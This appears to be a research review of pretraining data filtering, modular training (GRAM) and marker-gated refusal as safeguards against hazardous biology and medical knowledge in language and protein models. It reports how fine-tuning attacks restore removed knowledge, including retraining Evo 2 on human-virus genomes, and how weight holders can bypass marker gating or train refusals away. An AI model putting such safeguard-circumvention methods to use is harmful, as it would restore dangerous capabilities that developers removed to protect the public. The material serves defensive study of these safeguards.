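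Output classifiers protect against misuse only while they are running. In the 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic expected that its classifiers would rarely be down and let harmful queries through. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August 2026 that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without them over eleven months. Although the disclosure does not show that anyone obtained dangerous help, it illustrates why a developer might want a second safeguard that works differently. Knowledge a model never learned stays missing even when the classifiers fail.

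### O'Brien's reply

Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, replied to Wei in a personal capacity. He welcomed the account but thought the field needed more evidence before deciding for or against filtering. He asked how much dangerous knowledge Anthropic's filters had removed compared with related useful knowledge, and whether they used a simple list of banned words or several stages of classification. He also asked whether the company had tested its models on textbook questions or on long tasks designed by experts, and whether it had run the experiments Wei described or extrapolated from simpler ones.

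He also asked what had replaced the removed text. A developer who deletes hazardous virology and fills the gap with random web pages leaves the model with less biology overall. O'Brien said his own team had prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge by using replacement documents that were also about biology. In the statement, Wei did not say whether Anthropic did the same. If it did not, its broad filters may have looked more damaging than they had to be.

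Replacement text cannot help scientists whose work requires the hazardous material itself. For them, O'Brien proposed that the developer pretrain a model on filtered data and then make two versions. The first, for more than 99% of users, would have limited dual-use knowledge, perhaps up to the level of a first-year doctoral student. The developer would train the second further on everything the filter had removed and offer it only to people who had registered in advance, such as biologists. This would work because a filtered model can still learn the missing subject from enough text, which is also why adversarial fine-tuning works.

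O'Brien accepted that the case for filtering is debatable for a model like Claude, because Anthropic can screen its conversations. Nobody can do that for an open-weight model running on a user's own machine. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, largely agrees, writing in a July 2026 Anthropic statement that open-weight models are very difficult to guard or monitor and that a developer cannot withdraw them after release. Wei's preferred safeguard is not available for such models, so his argument does little to weaken the case for filtering their training data.

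Neither man could cite published results from a model near the frontier. O'Brien's evidence came from 7-billion-parameter models, and he expected simple filters to have difficulty removing content precisely. He said his organisation and another research group wanted to study how filtering changes as models grow but lacked the computing power.

### What Anthropic filtered for Claude Opus 4

Another participant in the discussion of Wei's post wrote that Anthropic had already applied some CBRN filtering to Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. According to this participant, Anthropic wanted to keep the model below its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) threshold. A model crosses that threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain CBRN weapons.

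Anthropic's main documents on the model neither confirm nor rule out this account. Its *System Card* (2025), a technical report on Claude Opus 4 and a smaller model, mentions several data cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification". Classification might mean a weapons filter, an ordinary quality filter or both. Anthropic uses the same words for its later model Claude Sonnet 5.5. The safeguards report for Claude Opus 4 lists screening, monitoring, user vetting and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. It does not list a pretraining filter, though the public version is redacted.

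The test results also do not show how well the filter worked. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 had "mixed performance on dangerous bioweapons-related knowledge", with better answers than earlier models in some areas and poor ones in others. A partly effective filter could produce this pattern, but so could ordinary unevenness in what a model learns. In one trial, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources averaged 25%, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards averaged 63%. The ratio of 2.53 was below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable, but close enough that the company could not rule out the need for its stricter ASL-3 protections and applied them as a precaution.

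These tests would not have isolated the effect of a filter, if there was one. Anthropic describes no otherwise identical, unfiltered model for comparison. It also gave the model search and research tools for its knowledge tests, which is realistic but lets the model look up what a filter had removed. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes a researcher who complained that OpenAI and Anthropic had the resources to filter but were so secretive that outsiders could not tell whether they did.

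### Putting the knowledge in removable modules

In July 2026, Anthropic and the technology company AE Studio published research on a method for giving trusted users dual-use knowledge and withholding it from everyone else, without training two models. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because each training run yields one model with one fixed set of abilities. The method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), trains on all the data but is meant to confine each hazardous subject to a part of the model that the developer can delete.

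GRAM builds on gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024. In ordinary training, every document can change every parameter. *Gradient Routing* describes how a developer can choose which parts of the network each piece of data updates, by blocking its updates to the rest. An earlier design, DEMix, gave each domain its own module, but the modules had no shared core, so each had to learn basic language separately. Anthropic had also worked earlier on confining dual-use knowledge to a removable subset of a model's parameters.

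As Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, explain, GRAM adds small groups of artificial neurons to each layer of the model, one group for each hazardous subject. The output of the altered part of a layer is

output = core(input) + m₁ × module₁(input) + m₂ × module₂(input) + …

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on a virology paper, both the core and the virology module help predict the text. The virology module always learns from the result, but the core learns only some of the time, half the time in the main experiment. On general text, the core always learns. A randomly chosen module is sometimes switched on as well, so that the core works well whether or not the modules are there. After training, deleting the virology module should remove most of the virology.

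Roland and colleagues measured the results with a compute ratio. They take a model's error in predicting text on a subject and find how far through training an ordinary model, trained on everything, reached the same error. If it did so 60% of the way through, the ratio is 0.60. A developer wants a ratio near 1 for knowledge to be kept and as low as possible for knowledge to be removed. Much of the improvement in predicting a virology paper comes from learning English and the conventions of scientific writing, so a ratio of 0.60 does not mean that the model has 60% of the knowledge.

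The first test used 2 million artificial children's stories on 48 topics. With the module for stories about alien encounters switched on, GRAM had a ratio of 0.99 for that topic, the same as a separately filtered model that had trained on it. For a topic that both were supposed to lack, GRAM scored 0.61 and the filtered model 0.65. In a more realistic test, the team trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering on both kept and removed subjects. Filtering took five training runs to produce the five combinations the team tested, while GRAM took one.

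The team also tested something close to O'Brien's proposal by training a base model on general text alone and then fine-tuning a separate copy on each dual-use subject. These copies performed about as well as models made by filtering. So did LoRA, a cheaper version that stores the additional knowledge in small add-ons to a single base model. Several LoRA add-ons interfered with one another when the team switched them on together, while GRAM's modules did not. At this scale, a developer could serve vetted users without paying for a second full training run.

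### How plain filtering fared in the same tests

All these tests assumed that every document had a correct label. When the team removed the labels from half of the data, filtering worked much less well. Unlabelled hazardous documents went into training as general text, and the filtered models reached a ratio of 0.85 on the subjects they were meant to lack, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. GRAM lets every module learn from unlabelled text, but Roland and colleagues found that the module for a text's subject learned much more from it than the other modules did. They think that once a module begins to specialise in virology, it absorbs most of what later virology papers teach, whether or not they are labelled.

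The 0.85 figure shows how much a filter depends on recall. If a filter misses half of the hazardous documents, the resulting model predicts hazardous text as well as an ordinary model does 85% of the way through training. Real classifiers can catch more than half, but their misses, unlike those in this experiment, are not random. They may consistently overlook one kind of document, such as forum posts or texts in another language, and leave almost all of that material in the training data. Nobody has yet shown that GRAM's advantage holds for such errors, and Roland and colleagues list this as an open question.

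The team trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones more text. As the models grew, the gap between filtered and ordinary models on the removed subjects widened, and fine-tuning recovered less of the missing knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* likewise found that removing single tokens becomes more effective with scale. Both results are evidence against the idea that larger models infer whatever a filter removes.

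They do not refute Wei, though. The gap is relative to an unfiltered model of the same size, and Roland and colleagues caution that the bigger filtered models were still better at the forgotten subjects in absolute terms. The danger from a model depends on its absolute ability. As models grow, a filter could remove a larger share of what they would have learned about weapons and still leave a large model useful to an attacker.

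The scaling runs also kept virology and removed the other three subjects, so they provide no direct evidence on how well a biology filter scales. Wei thought entanglement was worst in biology. The team labeled papers by source and category, such as a life-sciences repository for virology, which is easier than identifying hazardous pages in a web crawl. At the two largest sizes, the team trained each model only once.

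The fine-tuning attack was also mild, using about half a million tokens, about 1/600 as many as the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues say it represents an attacker with limited means and that even filtered models should partly recover under a heavier attack. They measured only how well the models predicted text, not whether they could answer questions or carry out tasks. They also do not know how later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would affect the separation between modules.

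Entanglement would limit GRAM as much as it limits filtering. If two subjects overlap heavily, separating them cleanly may be impossible, because the skills they share must go either into the core, where everyone can use them, or into the module, where ordinary users lose them. That loss is less serious with GRAM because vetted scientists can have the module back, so a developer could draw the boundary more broadly than with a single filtered model.

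Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues note that the method would take considerable engineering and add complexity that developers may want to avoid. They also suggest that a developer could delete the hazardous modules before releasing an open-weight model, and Amodei says modular training may be a promising way to make such models safer.

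### Marking hazardous text instead of removing it

A third approach, also from July 2026, leaves the knowledge in the model and controls when the model reveals it. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) describe Token Inoculation, a method they developed at the South Korean company NAVER. They take an existing model and train it further on WMDP's hazardous biology papers, with a special marker in front of the sentences they judge most hazardous. They then train it on questions about this material, teaching it to give the hazardous answer when the marker is present and to refuse when the marker is absent, as it is in the public version.

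Token Inoculation lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on WMDP biology from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below chance because refusals count as wrong answers. The model's average on a selection of MMLU subjects fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Ordinary refusal training lowered the WMDP score to 1.9% but cut the MMLU average to 47.9%, since the model also refused many harmless questions. The model trained with Token Inoculation still refused 30% of ordinary virology questions when it had to write its own answers.

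Lee and colleagues also found that versions of the model that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions while still answering harmless ones. The correlation was moderate, 0.54 across 24 training runs. If it holds more widely, a filtered model might be worse at recognising which questions to refuse, a drawback that tests of general knowledge do not measure. The comparison covered refusal training and several unlearning methods but no filtered model, so it cannot show whether marking works better than removal.

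Token Inoculation assumes that the developer keeps the model on its own servers and controls the marker. Typing the marker into a question did not unlock the hazardous answers. However, an attacker who had the model's parameters could insert the marker where the developer's software normally does, or train the refusals away. Lee and colleagues exclude such attackers and say that an open-weight release would need additional defences.

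## Filtering single tokens instead of whole documents

O'Brien's and Chen's teams kept or discarded whole documents. In January 2026, Neil Rathi, of Anthropic and Stanford University, and Alec Radford, an independent researcher, published *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They filtered individual tokens from the training data of small language models to remove medical knowledge while trying to keep biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for weapons knowledge because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities.

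### Why a document is a coarse unit

A web page about a military campaign may contain two sentences on how typhoid spreads. A document filter must either discard the whole page or keep those sentences. Pages like this are common in FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational web pages that Rathi and Radford used. Only about 23% of its documents contained no medical tokens, and in 37% medical tokens made up more than a tenth of the text. In the remaining 40% or so, medical tokens made up a tenth of the text or less, and a document filter would probably miss them unless it discarded a very large part of the corpus.

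Document filters also discard harmless text. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were labeled medical.

Models can learn from the traces a document filter leaves behind. Radford and colleagues noticed this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They trained it on English documents, but it learned some basic French from short quotations inside them.

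### Ignoring a token or replacing it

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of keeping a model from learning to predict medical tokens.

With loss masking, the training algorithm ignores the model's errors on medical tokens. In the sentence "The general caught typhoid and missed the battle", the model isn't trained to predict "typhoid", but the word is still part of the input when the model predicts "and missed the battle". Removal ignores the same errors and also replaces "typhoid" in the text with a placeholder.

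Loss masking keeps sentences coherent, but the model may still learn something about typhoid, because knowing what the word means can help it predict the words that follow. Removing the tokens prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

### How they labelled the tokens

Labelled tokens are harder to find or make than labelled documents. Rathi and Radford labelled tokens using the internal activity of an existing model, Google's Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activity down into thousands of features that each tend to respond to one kind of content. For example, one feature responds to references to health, and another to research on a particular drug.

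Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of each of about 16,000 features, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged which of them were medical. After Rathi and Radford dropped features with unreliable descriptions, 600 remained. They labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly, at four standard deviations above their average. They then extended the label to any neighbouring token that activated at least one medical feature, and repeated this until the labels stopped changing. This lets the label cover the whole phrase "insert the catheter", not just its last word.

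Running Gemma over an entire corpus would have taken too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used it to label a sample of 128,000 documents and trained a smaller classifier on 8.2 million tokens from them. The classifier combines two language models of 224 million parameters, one processing text from left to right and the other from right to left. It needs context on both sides to determine whether "virus" refers to a disease or to malicious software. On web documents, its F1 was 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a classifier built on ModernBERT-Large, the model that O'Brien and colleagues used.

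Rathi and Radford say that the classifier takes a small fraction of the compute used for pretraining. By the usual rules of thumb, scoring the text would take up to 8% of the compute used to train their largest model, and training the classifier's two language models would take about another 12%. Together, these are far more than the 0.83% that filtering added in *Deep Ignorance*, mostly because Rathi and Radford's models are so small. Using the same classifier for a model with 100 times as many parameters, trained on 100 times as much text, would bring the total under 0.1%.

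### What the 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones more text. At each size, they compared an unfiltered model with models trained using document filtering, loss masking and removal. They defined medicine to match the topics of the exams they used as tests. The definition includes symptoms, treatments, drugs, physiology and virology, but not psychiatry, public health or epidemiology.

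They first measured loss, the model's average error in predicting text it has not trained on. A good filter should produce high loss on medical papers while keeping loss low on biology papers, which contain related knowledge. They varied the threshold so that the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. For any given loss on medicine, token filtering produced a lower loss on biology than document filtering.

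To show how much medical knowledge a filter had removed, they converted the loss into an amount of compute:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical loss

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30-fold, and token removal caused one of more than 7,000-fold. The latter means that the model trained with token removal predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Rathi and Radford increased the training text in proportion to model size, so compute grows with the square of the size. A 30-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model of about 330 million parameters, and a 7,000-fold slowdown to one of about 22 million.

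The larger figure, 7,000, is less certain than the smaller one. The smallest unfiltered model had 61 million parameters and took about 1/890 of the compute of the largest, so Rathi and Radford apparently had to extend the trend line well below the smallest model they trained. The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering, and that trend matters more than the exact number.

Loss may also overstate how much knowledge filtering removes. Neither token method gives training in predicting medical words, so the model may assign those words low probabilities even when it understands some of the subject. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that this makes masking look more effective when measured by loss, and they also tested their largest models with questions.

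### Medical exams and health questions

Models trained with either document or token filtering scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, one Indian and one American. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered model on the American exam and on MMLU's medical subjects. Their scores dropped slightly on MMLU's biology questions and not noticeably on its other subjects.

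The difference between the methods was clearer when the models wrote answers to health questions that people commonly search for. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. With token filtering, the answers were three to four times less relevant and coherent than the unfiltered model's. They were also 10 times less correct according to the paper's text, or up to 20 times according to a chart caption. Document filtering reduced the quality of the answers less. All the models performed about equally well on general instructions.

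When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named food contaminated with the bacterium *Clostridium botulinum*. The document-filtered model also mentioned food but listed other bacteria, such as *Salmonella*, as the cause. The model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with removal defined a cold as a lack of heat.

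These answers show that the models had lost the meaning of common medical words, which is stronger evidence of lost knowledge than a low exam score. They also show that a filtered model may give a fluent but wrong answer without any sign that it lacks the knowledge. This would be useful when someone asks about a weapon but dangerous when a patient asks a medical question.

### How good the labels have to be

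The labels from Rathi and Radford's best classifier differed from those from Gemma on 11% of tokens, and the Gemma labels also contained mistakes. The researchers measured the effect of further errors by flipping some of the classifier's labels at random. The first few errors did the most harm, and the harm levelled off at high error rates.

A developer may not need labels as detailed as the ones from Gemma. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole sentences or documents, and each token got the label of the sentence or document it was in. Classifiers trained on these coarser labels were only slightly worse at identifying medical tokens. Filters built from them still worked, although they fell further behind as the models grew. Coarser labels could help with filtering weapons knowledge, because a small model such as Gemma may not have features fine enough to identify it.

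Real classifiers' mistakes are not random, so Rathi and Radford also trained a weak classifier and used its labels to train a stronger one. The stronger classifier was more accurate than the weak one at labelling tokens, but less accurate at labelling documents. This may be because a token classifier gets many training examples from each document, so mistakes in the weak classifier's labels are more likely to average out.

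Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective than filtering from the beginning. A developer who discovers unwanted content midway through training therefore cannot recover most of the benefit by filtering the remaining text.

### Training the medicine back in

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned their models on medical papers until the models predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model did. They compared filtering with RMU, the unlearning method that Li, Pan and colleagues introduced alongside WMDP. For the largest models, undoing removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, and undoing loss masking took three times as many. Removal was nearly nine times as hard to undo as document filtering.

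In November 2026, Maria Ios Glarou and Martin Jaggi of the Swiss university EPFL published *DETER*, which repeats the comparison with the same medical stand-in and finds a smaller advantage. The table gives their results for models of about 1 billion parameters. The first two rows show how much filtering increased the models' loss on the correct answers to exam questions.

| | Document filtering | Token removal |
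|---|---|---|
| Increase in loss, medical questions | 1.27 | 3.04 |
| Increase in loss, biology questions | 0.44 | 1.01 |
| Medical text needed to undo the filter | 0.10 million tokens | 0.23 million tokens |

Token removal was a little over twice as hard to undo as document filtering, but it also raised the loss on both medical and biology questions more than twice as much. With both methods, the loss on medical questions rose about three times as much as the loss on biology questions, so on this measure token removal was stronger than document filtering but no more selective. This is compatible with Rathi and Radford's result, because they compared the methods at equal medical loss across many thresholds, while Glarou and Jaggi used one setting for each method at this size. But it suggests that token removal's advantage depends on the settings and the test.

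In both studies, the attack needed few tokens compared with pretraining. The 0.23 million tokens in the table are about 170,000 words, the length of a long novel, and roughly 0.001% of the pretraining text. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) summarises Rathi and Radford's attacks as needing less than 0.2% of the pretraining tokens, a share that falls as models grow. Glarou and Jaggi also tried training the model against some of the removed medical documents, by periodically adjusting its parameters to make that text less likely. An attack then needed 2.09 million tokens, still only 0.01% of the pretraining text.

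An attacker with medical papers could therefore undo any of these filters with little compute. But matching the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers may not restore all of the model's medical ability. In Glarou and Jaggi's longer attacks, the model that had been trained against medical documents still answered medical questions worse than the document-filtered model, even after it had passed the point of matching that loss.

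### Whether a model must know a subject to refuse it

Critics of filtering have argued that a model needs to know a subject to handle it properly. A model that has rarely encountered abuse, for example, may not recognise it, and its developer may then struggle to teach it what to avoid.

Research on toxic language supports this argument. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on text filtered for toxic documents at several thresholds. Models trained with stricter filters wrote less toxic text but were worse at identifying it, even after fine-tuning for that task. Models identified it best when the researchers instead removed the least toxic documents.

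*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of adding posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content, to a fixed amount of clean text. A model trained with 10% 4chan text initially scored 49.5 out of 100 for toxicity on one set of prompts, compared with 41.4 for a model trained only on clean text. The researchers then steered both models away from toxicity by adjusting their internal activity as they generated text. With mild steering, the score fell to 16.3 for the model trained with 4chan text and 36.3 for the model trained without it. The researchers think that training on more abusive text gave the model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which was easier to suppress without disturbing anything else. The benefit shrank when the share of 4chan text rose above 10%.

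If the same were true of medicine, a model trained without medical content would be hard to teach to refuse medical questions. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer general ones, then asking them new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and didn't refuse notably more general questions. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one.

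The document-filtered model did poorly, refusing general questions almost as often as health questions. It did better when the researchers trained the models to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence, so its poor results were partly due to the form of the refusal.

Rathi and Radford attribute the contrast with toxicity to a difference in what the model has to recognise. Toxic text mostly uses ordinary words in hostile ways, so recognising it requires an understanding of how people use those words. A model trained with token removal has had almost no practice with medical words, so it can learn to refuse medical questions just by refusing unfamiliar material. This may also explain the document-filtered model's trouble, since that model still encountered medical words in the documents the filter kept.

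The same explanation predicts that a filtered model will be bad at telling one missing subject from another, and a further test supports this. Small models trained with token filtering distinguished medical from non-medical text about as well as an unfiltered model, but were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse all questions in the forget domain, but would find it harder to train it to refuse only some of them.

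This limit is consistent with Lee, Han and Yun's finding that models with more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous biology questions while answering harmless ones. Their models had to distinguish between questions within biology, whereas Rathi and Radford's only had to separate medicine from everything else. The objection therefore has some force when a developer wants a model to make fine distinctions within the filtered subject, but not when the model can refuse every question on that subject.

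### Whether large models make filtering pointless

In May 2026, Christopher Mohri, John Duchi and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University published *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which concludes that with enough compute it is best not to filter the data. The title alludes to Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that methods built on human judgement eventually lose to simpler ones that use more computing power.

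Mohri and colleagues applied five filters meant to improve quality to random samples of Common Crawl. The strictest was the one that produced DCLM-Baseline. They trained models of different sizes on the filtered and unfiltered versions, often repeating the text many times, and measured loss on other collections of general text. Small models did better when trained on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters, given enough training, did better with the unfiltered sample than with any of the filtered versions.

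Even documents with their words in random order eventually improved the larger models when added to the training data. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "Paris" and "France" close together, and that a large model can learn from this.

For a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that training on everything would start to outperform training on the output of one standard filter at about 10³⁰ operations, 2,000 times the compute of the largest training run they cite, from 2025. Filtering can still give better results at smaller budgets. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* that repeating a heavily filtered dataset up to ten times could beat a single pass through the unfiltered collection, which was ten times larger.

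The paper's main result is not evidence against removing a hazardous subject, because the two kinds of filter have different aims. A quality filter fails if the model would have learned more from the whole corpus, whereas a filter for medicine or weapons is meant to make the model learn less about that subject. Mohri and colleagues did not test whether a model could recover knowledge that a filter had removed. They explain that unfiltered text helps because it contains useful information, which implies that removing information has an effect.

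A hazard filter loses something of value when it removes harmless text, but the loss should be modest when the target is small. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed less than a tenth of the documents, while the quality filters removed between half and 98% of the text. Token filtering would reduce this loss further because it keeps the harmless parts of documents that also contain hazardous text.

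The more serious problem is the text that a filter misses. If large models can learn from shuffled words, they may also learn from hazardous fragments in forum posts or badly scanned papers, especially when a developer repeats the corpus many times. Rathi and Radford similarly suggest that filtering might become less effective again in very large models, which could learn a dangerous skill from a few missed examples. In their own results, filtering becomes more effective as models grow, but those results only go up to 1.8 billion parameters.

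### From medicine to weapons

Medical content is also easier to filter than weapons content in some respects. Medicine has a large vocabulary of its own and makes up a substantial part of FineWeb-Edu, so examples for training a classifier are plentiful. Knowledge specific to biological weapons is much rarer, and the tokens that describe a dangerous step may look the same as those in a vaccine study.

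The experiment also did not test whether filtering can separate dangerous virology from safe virology, the distinction that matters most for biological weapons. Rathi and Radford put all of virology in the forget domain, together with the rest of medicine. A developer who wants a model to help with vaccines would have to keep the safe parts. Rathi and Radford concede that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information and, like Kyle O'Brien, suggest a filtered model for the public and an unfiltered one for trusted users.

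Another difficulty is that Rathi and Radford's classifier removes text about a subject, which is not quite the same as text that teaches a skill. A general lesson in laboratory technique, for example, may improve a model's ability in the forget domain without mentioning that domain. As future work, they propose a more precise filter that would measure how much each token contributes to the unwanted skill.

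They also used models far more capable than the ones they were training. Gemma 2 9B has five times as many parameters as their largest model, and Claude Sonnet 4 is stronger still. A developer training a new frontier model would have to label its data with weaker models. This could work, as suggested by the test in which a classifier outperformed its teacher, but that classifier only had to recognise medical words on educational web pages.

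## Filtering viral proteins from biological models

Rathi and Radford needed several AI models to identify which words on a web page were medical. Protein and DNA sequences rarely pose this problem, because public databases record which organism each sequence came from, so a developer can use the labels to exclude viruses. Biological models therefore show what filtering achieves when the unwanted content is easy to find.

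### How protein and genome models work

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, using a different letter for each of the 20 standard amino acids. The order of the amino acids largely determines how the protein folds and what it does. A protein language model trains on millions of these strings, much as a chatbot's model trains on sentences. Meta's ESM-2 models learn to predict hidden letters from the rest of the string. Genome models such as Evo 2 learn to predict the next letter of a DNA sequence, which is written with only four letters.

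To predict well, a model has to learn the patterns left by evolution. If thousands of related proteins have the same amino acid at one position, a change there probably does damage. Scientists use such predictions to judge which mutations cause disease and to design new proteins, but the same ability is dual-use when applied to viruses.

*Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a summary from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that developers usually release these models with open weights. Developers cannot screen what users do with the models afterwards, so filtering the training data has become the standard safeguard.

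The labels make this filtering simple. Maiwald and colleagues, who ran the largest experiment of this kind, looked up each protein's organism in a standard taxonomy and each virus's hosts in a second database. Unlike O'Brien and colleagues, they didn't need to train a classifier. They made only about a dozen corrections by hand, such as adding three viruses that cause human disease but had no human host listed.

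A label gives a sequence's origin, though, not how dangerous it is. Filtering by label can also miss close relatives of viral sequences. Retroviruses, for example, insert their genes into the DNA of the animals they infect, and remnants of old infections survive in animal genomes, labeled as the animal's own.

### Evo 2 and ESM3-open

*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) describes a model that the non-profit Arc Institute built with Nvidia and several universities. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. To avoid giving the public a tool for designing viruses that harm people, the developers left out of the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi.

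They then checked whether the exclusion had worked. Evo 2 was poor at predicting the excluded genomes, and its scores were unrelated to the measured effects of mutations in proteins from human viruses. When the team tried to make it produce such proteins, its output was effectively random.

The developers kept bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, in the training data. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a review of the model's first year, reports that researchers have since used AI to design working bacteriophages, which might help treat antibiotic-resistant infections. Sorting viruses by host let the developers keep this useful material, but the same separation would be much harder in web text.

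ESM3 is a protein model that works with a protein's sequence, structure and function together. Its makers kept the largest version (98 billion parameters) closed and released a small version, ESM3-open. According to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, they removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. They also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what proteins do. Maiwald and colleagues cite the makers' finding that the exclusion substantially worsened predictions about mutations in viral proteins and did little harm elsewhere.

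Brixi and colleagues warned that further training might get around their safeguard. Two teams have since tested this.

### Training Evo 2 on what it had missed

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) further trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on genomes from 110 viruses that harm humans. As a control, they trained another copy on bacteriophages. They compared the models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely letters a model is choosing between. The genetic alphabet has four letters, so guessing at random gives a perplexity of 4.

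| Version of Evo 2 | Perplexity on the 110 viruses | Perplexity on 12 other human viruses |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| Trained further on bacteriophages | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Trained further on human viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 |

The released model was barely better than guessing. Further training greatly improved its performance on the 110 viruses, but some of that gain may be memorisation. On viruses that none of the versions had trained on, the improvement was small, and the difference from the bacteriophage version was not statistically significant.

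The team also tested whether the models could identify which mutations help SARS-CoV-2 escape antibodies. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the released model did no better than chance. The version trained on human viruses scored 0.59, although its training had not included SARS-CoV-2. An existing specialised tool scored 0.8, so someone with this aim would do better to use that. The experiment did not test whether further training restored the ability to generate viral sequences, which may matter more for misuse.

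*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che et al., 2025) found faster recovery in some cases. After less than one chip-hour of training on a group of closely related viruses, with one species held back, Evo 2 could predict that species about as well as harmless DNA. Training helped less when the held-back viruses were more distantly related. Perplexity on the held-back group fell by about 20% in one viral family and did not fall significantly in another.

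Wei and colleagues also measured how well Evo 2 ranked mutations by their effects on viral proteins. After 29 chip-hours of training, its average correlation with laboratory results rose from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of ESM-2, whose makers had not filtered out viruses. A perfect ranking would score 1, so neither model ranked the mutations well. They describe the correlation as modest and say Evo 2's abilities cannot readily be exploited for harm.

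More surprisingly, the researchers reached 0.159 without training Evo 2 further, by examining its internal activity instead of its output. They conclude that the model had learned relevant information despite the filter. But Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that had not been trained on DNA sequences, reached about two thirds of that figure in the same test. Much of the signal may therefore come from the examples the researchers used to interpret the activity, rather than from anything Evo 2 had learned about viruses.

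Neither team could compare the filtered Evo 2 with an otherwise identical model that was also trained on the excluded viruses, so it is hard to tell how much capability the filter removed or how much of it further training restored.

### A controlled experiment with ESM-2

Maiwald and colleagues provided the missing comparison in October 2026, in a study led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the University of Oxford. They trained 23 models from scratch using the ESM-2 design, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some on the full corpus of 49.5 million proteins and others on filtered versions.

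They used four nested filters, so each one in the table also removes everything removed by the filters below it.

| What the filter removes | Proteins removed | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|
| All viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

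The team tested the models in three ways. First, the models predicted hidden amino acids, the same task they were trained on. Second, they ranked mutations by their effects, and the team compared the rankings with laboratory measurements from 31 experiments on viral proteins and 186 on other proteins. Third, they predicted which distant parts of a protein chain touch each other once the chain has folded.

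Filtering made models of every size worse at predicting amino acids in viral proteins. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter raised perplexity on viral proteins by about 17%, and the narrowest raised it by about 11%. The narrowest filter had nearly two thirds of the broadest filter's effect, even though the broadest filter removed 42 times as many proteins.

Filtering hardly changed the models' performance on non-viral proteins. Perplexity stayed within 1% of the unfiltered models', even with the broadest filter, which removed more than four non-viral proteins for every viral one. In the folding test, the two largest models trained without viral proteins did 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points better on non-viral proteins than the unfiltered models.

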